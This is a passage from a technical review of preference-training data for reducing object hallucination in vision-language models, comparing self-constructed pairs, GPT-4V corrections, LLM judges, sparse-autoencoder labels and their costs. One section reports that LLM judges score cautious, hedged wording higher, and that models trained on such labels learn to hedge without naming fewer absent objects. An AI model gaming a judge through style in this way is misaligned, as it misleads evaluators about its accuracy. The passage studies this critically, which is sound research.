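Lim and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of 5,200 pairs. In one set, LLaVA-1.5 corrected its own faulty descriptions, as it normally does in AVES-DPO. In the other, GPT-4V wrote the corrections.

| Author of the corrections | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | Invented objects on AMBER |
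|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.4% | 32.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4V | 38.4% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.2% | 12.6% | 3.3% |

Lim and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar wording. They compared the average log-probability per token that LLaVA-1.5 assigned to the original and corrected versions of 200 descriptions. Its own corrections scored about the same as the originals, while GPT-4V's scored clearly lower. Even after training on GPT-4V's corrections, LLaVA-1.5 didn't assign them clearly higher probabilities than the originals.

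But the two sets also differ in how thoroughly they were checked. AVES-DPO used outside verifiers to identify what LLaVA-1.5 should correct, then to discard descriptions that kept failing their checks. For GPT-4V, Lim and colleagues mention only an instruction to remove hallucinations and add detail. Their appendix explains the checks at length but doesn't mention using them on GPT-4V's text, so those corrections apparently went into training unchecked.

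This could matter a great deal, because GPT-4V also invents objects. In the same paper, 29.0% of its descriptions contained an invented object. If its corrections were about as reliable, more than a quarter of the preferred answers would contain one. Before the final check, 40.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's corrections did. That check may therefore have contributed more to AVES-DPO's result than which model wrote the text.

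Lim and colleagues also don't report coverage for the model trained on GPT-4V's corrections. With the self-corrections, coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. If the model trained on GPT-4V's corrections continued to name as many objects as before, its higher hallucination rate would partly reflect fuller descriptions. A fair test would send both sets of corrections through the same verifiers and report coverage for both models.

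OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes the model on GPT-4V's corrections before preference training, shows that external corrections can help. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 11.6% of its AMBER descriptions and had a coverage of 47.9%. OPA-DPO's one-point lead over AVES-DPO means little because the results come from separate studies.

#### Stronger writers, weaker pairs

Nam and Jeong ran a more controlled test of which model should write the candidate descriptions. They varied only that model, keeping the hints about each photograph fixed and always training LLaVA-1.5-7B.

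| Writer of the candidate descriptions | Average of five hallucination scores | Average of three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 | 42.1 |

All three external writers are much stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet their descriptions made worse training data. Weak correction by an outdated GPT-4V can't explain this result.

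In this test, however, the same model wrote both the preferred and rejected descriptions in each pair. When that model was GPT-5 mini, the rejected descriptions contained its own mistakes, which LLaVA-1.5 may rarely make. A strong model's best and worst descriptions may also both be correct. The results are therefore good evidence that the rejected descriptions should come from the model being trained, but weaker evidence about where the preferred ones should come from.

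External models did less harm when they supplied only background information. In an earlier step, which produces the hints, a model captions the photographs for the image generator. Nam and Jeong also varied this captioning model. The hallucination average was between 4.3 and 5.1 with external captions, compared with 3.7 with LLaVA-1.5's own.

#### Reference answers and mixed data

Lu and colleagues tested the preferred answers in APASI by replacing the model's own descriptions with reference answers from its instruction data and injecting errors into those instead. With either source, 38.1% of the trained model's Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object. The object-level hallucination rate was 9.2% with the model's own descriptions and 9.7% with the reference answers.

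This test could hardly have produced a large difference. The two answers in an APASI pair are identical except for the injected sentences, so the rest of the wording has little effect on the loss. LLaVA-1.5 had also trained on these references before, and some of them don't match their images. The result shows that APASI can work without reference answers, but not that a model's own descriptions are as good as carefully checked ones.

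Adding POVID's 17,000 pairs to APASI's 23,000 self-constructed pairs lowered the share of hallucinated descriptions from 38.1% to 34.9%. The combined set was larger, though, and adding more self-constructed pairs might have helped just as much. APASI's results with 6,000, 23,000 and 130,000 pairs suggest that 40,000 self-constructed pairs would have lowered the share to roughly 33% to 35%.

### Judges that reward cautious wording

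Many external datasets rely on a large model to decide which answer is better. Liang and colleagues tested whether such judges respond to style as well as accuracy. They used fixed rules to reword LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench. The rules changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and gave each answer an opening phrase about the visual information in the image and a filler sentence at the end. None of these changes added a new claim about the image.

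| Judge | Original score (0 to 6) | Score after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

The increases are small but statistically significant for all three judges. The judges also marked between one and three fewer answers as hallucinated.

Part of the increase may be reasonable. If the image contains no chair, "there appears to be a chair" is a weaker claim than "there is a chair", so a judge could fairly penalise it less. That reasoning does not apply to the opening phrase or the filler, but Liang and colleagues did not test the three changes separately. They also kept MMHal-Bench's original prompts, which give the judge a list of objects instead of the image. Judges given the image may behave differently.

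Access to the image can change a score. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple introduced a version of the benchmark in which the judge is given the image. They also proposed a way to make preference pairs without annotators or other models. Lim and colleagues used both versions of the benchmark. Without the image, the judge gave AVES-DPO's 7B model 2.35 and SENTINEL's 2.04. With the image, the scores were 2.32 and 2.38, which reversed their order. LLaVA-RLHF's score dropped from 2.06 to 1.55.

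#### From the labels to the trained model

A preference for cautious wording also shows up in VLFeedback, a dataset by Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) that contains answers from 12 multimodal models, rated by GPT-4V. Liang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers of similar length. The preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "suggests" or "appears to be", as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794).

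After DPO on these labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before across three benchmarks. On MMHal-Bench, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Longer answers may account for some of the increase, since these counts are not per word.

CHAIR-style scores count any mentioned object that is not in the image as a hallucination, even if the model hedges. A model that learns to hedge may therefore get higher ratings from a judge without naming fewer absent objects.

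### Labels from the model's own internal features

Liang and colleagues replaced the judge with a measurement inside the model being trained. Their method, MA-SAE (modality-aware sparse autoencoder), breaks the activity in one of the model's middle layers into separate features. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it divides 20,480 features into three banks:

- **Image features** (6,144) can respond only to image tokens. They often capture background or layout.
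- **Text features** (6,144) can respond only to words. Some respond to hedges such as "seems to".
- **Shared features** (8,192) can respond to both. One of them responds to zebras in an image and to the word "zebra".

For each token, the autoencoder keeps the 27 strongest features from the bank for that token's type and the 37 strongest shared features. It learns to reconstruct the original activity from them. A second loss makes each shared feature respond to matching images and texts, and discourages features from duplicating each other.

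To score an answer, the method collects the shared features that respond to at least one of its words ($S_T$) and those that respond to at least one part of the image ($S_V$). The grounding score is

$$G=\frac{|S_V\cap S_T|}{|S_T|}.$$

Suppose an answer activates 40 shared features and the image activates 32 of them. The score is 32/40, or 0.80. If a second answer adds an invented bottle, it might activate five more shared features, only one of which the image also activates. Its score would be 33/45, or 0.73, so the first answer becomes the preferred one. Hedges should have little effect because the text features don't enter the score.

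These labels need no outside judge. When LLaVA-1.5 also generates the answers, the pairs are strictly self-constructed, although the autoencoder is trained on 150,000 existing conversations about images.

#### Same answers, different labels

For the main test, Liang and colleagues drew two answers per prompt from VLFeedback. Every labelling method received the same two answers, and the training settings were identical. They then repeated the comparison with answers the model had written itself.

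| Labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Source of the answers | Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 52.7% | 35.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4V ratings | VLFeedback | 43.7% | 32.7% | 54.3% |
| CLIP similarity | VLFeedback | 42.3% | 30.4% | 55.3% |
| MA-SAE | VLFeedback | 18.7% | 17.2% | 48.0% |
| Judge model | Model's own | 42.3% | 28.7% | 50.8% |
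| MA-SAE | Model's own | 23.0% | 23.8% | 51.0% |

On Object HalBench, changing the labels affected the hallucination rate much more than changing the source of the answers. With judge labels, switching to the model's own answers lowered the rate only from 43.7% to 42.3%, a difference of four descriptions out of 300. The switch helped more on AMBER, especially for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose rate fell from 33.6% to 23.0%.

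This seems to conflict with Nam and Jeong's finding that the writer matters a great deal. The external answers may explain the difference. VLFeedback mixes answers from 12 models of varying quality, so its rejected answers probably include many of the mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 makes. Descriptions from a single strong model are less likely to include them.

Training InternVL3-8B, a newer model, on its own answers with MA-SAE labels reduced the share of its AMBER descriptions containing hallucinations from 62.4% to 45.4%. With judge labels for its own answers, the share was 60.6%. Coverage barely changed with MA-SAE labels, from 71.2% to 71.1%.

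Internal features don't always make good labels. Without the separate image and text banks, LLaVA-1.5-7B's on-policy hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 42.3%, no better than with the judge. SAE-V, an earlier method based on an ordinary sparse autoencoder, raised the rate to 59.3% with the VLFeedback answers.

The choice of labels also mattered less with a better loss. When Liang and colleagues switched to mDPO, which adds a comparison between images, the gap between the VLFeedback results with GPT-4V's ratings (37.3%) and with MA-SAE (30.7%) shrank from 25 points to about 7.

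#### Length and coverage

Labels based on the grounding score may favour short answers, because an answer that names one clearly visible object can get a perfect score. In the VLFeedback pairs, MA-SAE labelled the shorter answer as preferred 76% of the time, and the median difference in length was 52%. This probably explains why coverage fell to 48.0%. With the model's own answers, the preferred one was shorter in 59% of pairs, and the median difference was only 14%.

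Liang and colleagues ran two further checks. They took more than 2,000 captions without invented objects and replaced one object in each with one that was not in the image. The two versions had the same style and almost the same length, so a judge could not pick the correct one by preferring shorter text.

| Labels | Correct with a random absent object | Correct with a plausible absent object |
|---|---|---|
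| Judge model | 81.6% | 79.3% |
| MA-SAE in LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.3% | 88.4% |
| MA-SAE in LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.6% | 90.5% |
| MA-SAE in InternVL3-8B | 95.6% | 88.7% |

Here "correct" means that the method preferred the caption that did not mention an object absent from the image. The result is direct evidence of more accurate labels, at least for objects.

Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one trained on GPT-4V's ratings and the other on MA-SAE's labels, named exactly the same real objects in 442 AMBER images. On those images, the first version hallucinated in 31.7% of its descriptions and the second in 15.8%. For the 13B models, the figures were 32.4% and 17.5% on 479 images. Fewer mentions of real objects therefore can't explain the lower rates with MA-SAE's labels.

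The on-policy comparison is a useful additional check because the two 7B models had nearly equal coverage on all the AMBER images. MA-SAE led by 4.9 points there, much less than its 19-point lead on Object HalBench, which doesn't report coverage. The exact size of the benefit therefore remains uncertain.

All these tests concern objects. A shared feature for "red" could respond to a red car in the image even if the answer says a bus is red, so the score might miss this binding error. Liang and colleagues point out that the features come from words in context and might still reflect the difference, but they did not test attributes or relations.

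### Why agreement with another model is not accuracy

Oh and colleagues checked OSPO's self-scoring by comparing Janus-Pro-7B's answers to yes/no questions about the generated images with those of InternVL3.5-14B, a stronger vision-language model. The answers matched 87% of the time overall, 91% for attributes and 80% for layout.

Suppose the two models give the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions. An agreement rate of 87% then means that both are right on 77%, and Janus-Pro's accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 90%. Models that use similar encoders and training data are likely to share some errors, probably including errors about position.

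Agreement can also be high by chance. If each model answered "yes" to 90% of the questions without looking at the image, they would agree about 82% of the time. A small set of human-answered questions would measure accuracy directly.

Oh and colleagues then filtered the data with InternVL3.5-14B and trained Janus-Pro-7B again:

| Model that checks the pairs | T2I-CompBench++ attributes | T2I-CompBench++ layout | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
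|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.756 | 0.447 | 0.830 | 85.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.756 | 0.440 | 0.824 | 85.8 |

They conclude that self-scoring doesn't introduce meaningful confirmation bias. The results support using Janus-Pro as OSPO's filter, but the experiment tests little else. OSPO's labels come from the edited prompts, and the scores only determine which pairs to keep. Filtering and selection together added little to the benchmark scores, so even a much better judge would have had little room to improve them. In SILMM, where the model's answers determine the labels, a stronger judge might make a larger difference.

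The same caution applies to ViPSy. Nam and Jeong found that Qwen3-VL-30B chose the same description as Qwen2.5-VL-72B 98.4% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 95.8% of the time. This shows that their method doesn't depend much on which of these three judges is used, but the judges could still agree on wrong choices, especially since two of them belong to the same model family.

### What external data can add

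#### Errors that the model cannot detect

If a model's encoder doesn't record the colour of a truck, the model may write the wrong colour and then confirm it when asked. A label from a person or a stronger model can't restore the missing detail, but it keeps training from rewarding the wrong answer.

In RLHF-V, training on about 1,400 human-corrected answers reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by about a third. RLHF-V's human-labelled pairs helped LLaVA-1.5-7B much less, perhaps because that model was unlikely to produce much of the preferred wording itself. Human corrections are probably most useful when people correct the answers of the model that will train on them.

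Lu and colleagues argue the opposite, that external feedback limits how far a model can improve. As the model gets better, it may catch up with a fixed judge, which can then no longer find its mistakes. RLAIF-V shows that this limit is not strict, since LLaVA-1.5-7B ended up with fewer hallucinated descriptions than the model that had labelled its answers. A self-judging model with a frozen encoder also has a limit, because more rounds of training don't give it new visual information.

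#### Confirmation bias over several rounds

Confirmation bias is the risk that a model's errors in judging its own outputs reinforce its errors in generating them. Suppose a model often accepts "red" as the colour of a green truck. Some preference pairs will then favour "red", and training on them will make the model more likely to write it. In the next round, the model may also accept "red" more readily.

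OSPO's results over three rounds are some evidence against a severe build-up of bias. Scores on external benchmarks rose slightly or stayed level after the first round. But OSPO is less vulnerable than most methods because its labels don't depend on the model's judgment. The comparison with InternVL3.5-14B covers only the first round, before any bias could accumulate.

A practical safeguard is to test the model after every training round on a fixed set of a few hundred yes/no questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions, with answers supplied by people. Accuracy should not fall on any of the four types. If the model's confidence grows while its accuracy stays the same, the next round needs an external judge.

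#### Variety and counting

A model that writes its own prompts can leave out kinds of objects or scenes. Oh and colleagues measured the variety of OSPO's prompts with Self-BLEU, which ranges from 0 for no shared phrases to 1 for identical texts. The score was 0.067 overall and 0.313 for complex prompts, so the wording was quite varied. But Self-BLEU can't identify which kinds of objects or scenes are missing. Adding external prompts can fill such gaps without requiring external labels.

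SUDER, which used COCO images, counted better than OSPO, but no experiment shows that the external images caused the advantage.

### What the data cost

#### Computing time

Oh and colleagues timed every stage of OSPO on eight A100 GPUs:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write the prompts | 0.07 |
| Edit the prompts and add detail | 5.06 |
| Draw the images and locate the objects | 6.80 |
| Write and answer the questions | 6.45 |
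| Train on the pairs | 1.83 |
| **Total** | **20.21** |

The total is about 162 GPU-hours, of which 91% goes into making the data. This share is high mainly because the model generates six images for each of 25,000 prompts, or 150,000 in total, to obtain 20,000 usable pairs. Each pair takes about 26 seconds of GPU time to make.

OSPO still takes less computing time than the alternatives that Oh and colleagues timed. SILMM draws 30 images per prompt and took longer. T2I-R1 and FocusDiff, which use reinforcement learning with several reward models or image-editing data, achieved comparable scores but needed much more computation.

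APASI's text pairs need far less computing. On eight V100 GPUs, an older and slower type, Lu and colleagues generated the descriptions in 80 minutes, built the co-occurrence graph in 3, injected the errors in 80 and trained the model in 360. One round takes about 520 minutes, or 69 GPU-hours, and 31% of that time goes to making data. This works out at a little over 3 seconds of GPU time per pair.

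With self-constructed data, each new model needs its own preference pairs. Lu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B each generate its own version of the dataset. An external dataset requires no new labelling when the model changes, although its answers may suit the new model less well.

Preference training can also be an alternative to a larger model. After APASI, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 38.1% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 49.2% for the 13B version without APASI. Both scored 33.5 on MM-Vet. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so the savings could quickly cover the cost of the 69 GPU-hours.

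#### Prices of labels

LLaVA-RLHF gives the clearest published price for human labels, which works out to 30 cents per comparison. At that rate, labeling 23,000 pairs would cost about $7,000. Corrections probably cost more than comparisons because people have to find and rewrite the errors.

Lim and colleagues don't report what their GPT-4V corrections cost. OpenAI's list price in late 2023 was 1 cent per thousand input tokens and 3 cents per thousand output tokens. A correction with about 1,300 input tokens and 250 output tokens would have cost roughly 2 cents, and all 5,200 would have cost about $110.

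By comparison, making APASI's 23,000 pairs takes about 21 GPU-hours, which costs a little over 40 dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour. At the same rate, OSPO's full round would cost about 320 dollars. Human labels are therefore expensive, but labels from a commercial model can be cheap enough that price alone is a weak reason to avoid them.

#### The hidden cost of "self" methods

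Several methods that describe their feedback as coming from the model itself run a number of other models:

| Method | Outside help in making the pairs | Reported price or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 3,000 dollars for 10,000 comparisons |
| AVES-DPO | Two detectors, two Qwen3-VL models, two parsing models, one text-embedding model | One RTX 6000 Ada GPU |
| SENTINEL | Two detectors and a parser | Not compared here |
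| ViPSy | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Two B200 GPUs |
| MA-SAE with the model's own answers | None for the labels, after training the autoencoder | One A100 for the autoencoder, four for preference training |
| APASI | Synonym lists | 69 GPU-hours on V100s |
| OSPO | A language parser to find the objects | 162 GPU-hours on A100s |

ViPSy is particularly compute-intensive. For each photograph, LLaVA-1.5 generates eight captions and eight candidate descriptions, and the image generator produces eight pictures. The 72-billion-parameter judge then takes ten calls to make eight comparisons, combine them into a hint and choose the pair. Building 7,000 pairs requires about 56,000 generated pictures and 70,000 calls to the judge.

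Most of this work seems avoidable. When Nam and Jeong replaced the generated pictures with simple crops of the photograph, the average hallucination score was 4.8 instead of 3.7, which kept about 95% of the full improvement without an image generator. Leaving out the hints entirely still gave about 84% of the improvement, and the judge only had to make the final choice. A team with a small budget could start there and add the other steps only if they help enough in its own tests.

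### Which source suits which situation

For most image-description tasks, a good starting point is to let the model write both answers and use the cheapest verifier that is accurate for the target errors. A dataset can use different verifiers for different types of error, such as detector labels for objects and human labels for positions.

| Situation | Suitable source | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
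| The model invents common objects | Its own answers with labels from two detectors | Detectors are cheap and handle many everyday objects |
| The model gets colours or shapes wrong but answers yes/no questions about them accurately | Its own answers and labels | Accuracy on questions with known answers should be high for each type of error |
| The model also fails those yes/no questions | Its own answers with labels from people or a stronger model | Its own labels would often reward the error; the encoder may need training too |
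| The images are specialised, such as medical scans | Corrections by experts to the model's own answers | General detectors and judges may be unreliable |
| The images must stay in-house and no money is available for labels | Injected errors, as in APASI, or MA-SAE labels | A person should still check about 100 pairs |
| A public set of answers already exists | New labels from MA-SAE, or fine-tuning on the preferred answers first | Judge labels may reward style, and the wording may be unfamiliar |
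| A unified model generates images | Its own prompts and images, as in OSPO | An outside judge is most useful for positions and counting |
| The plan includes several rounds | Its own data plus a fixed test set with human answers | The test set can reveal confirmation bias before it builds up |
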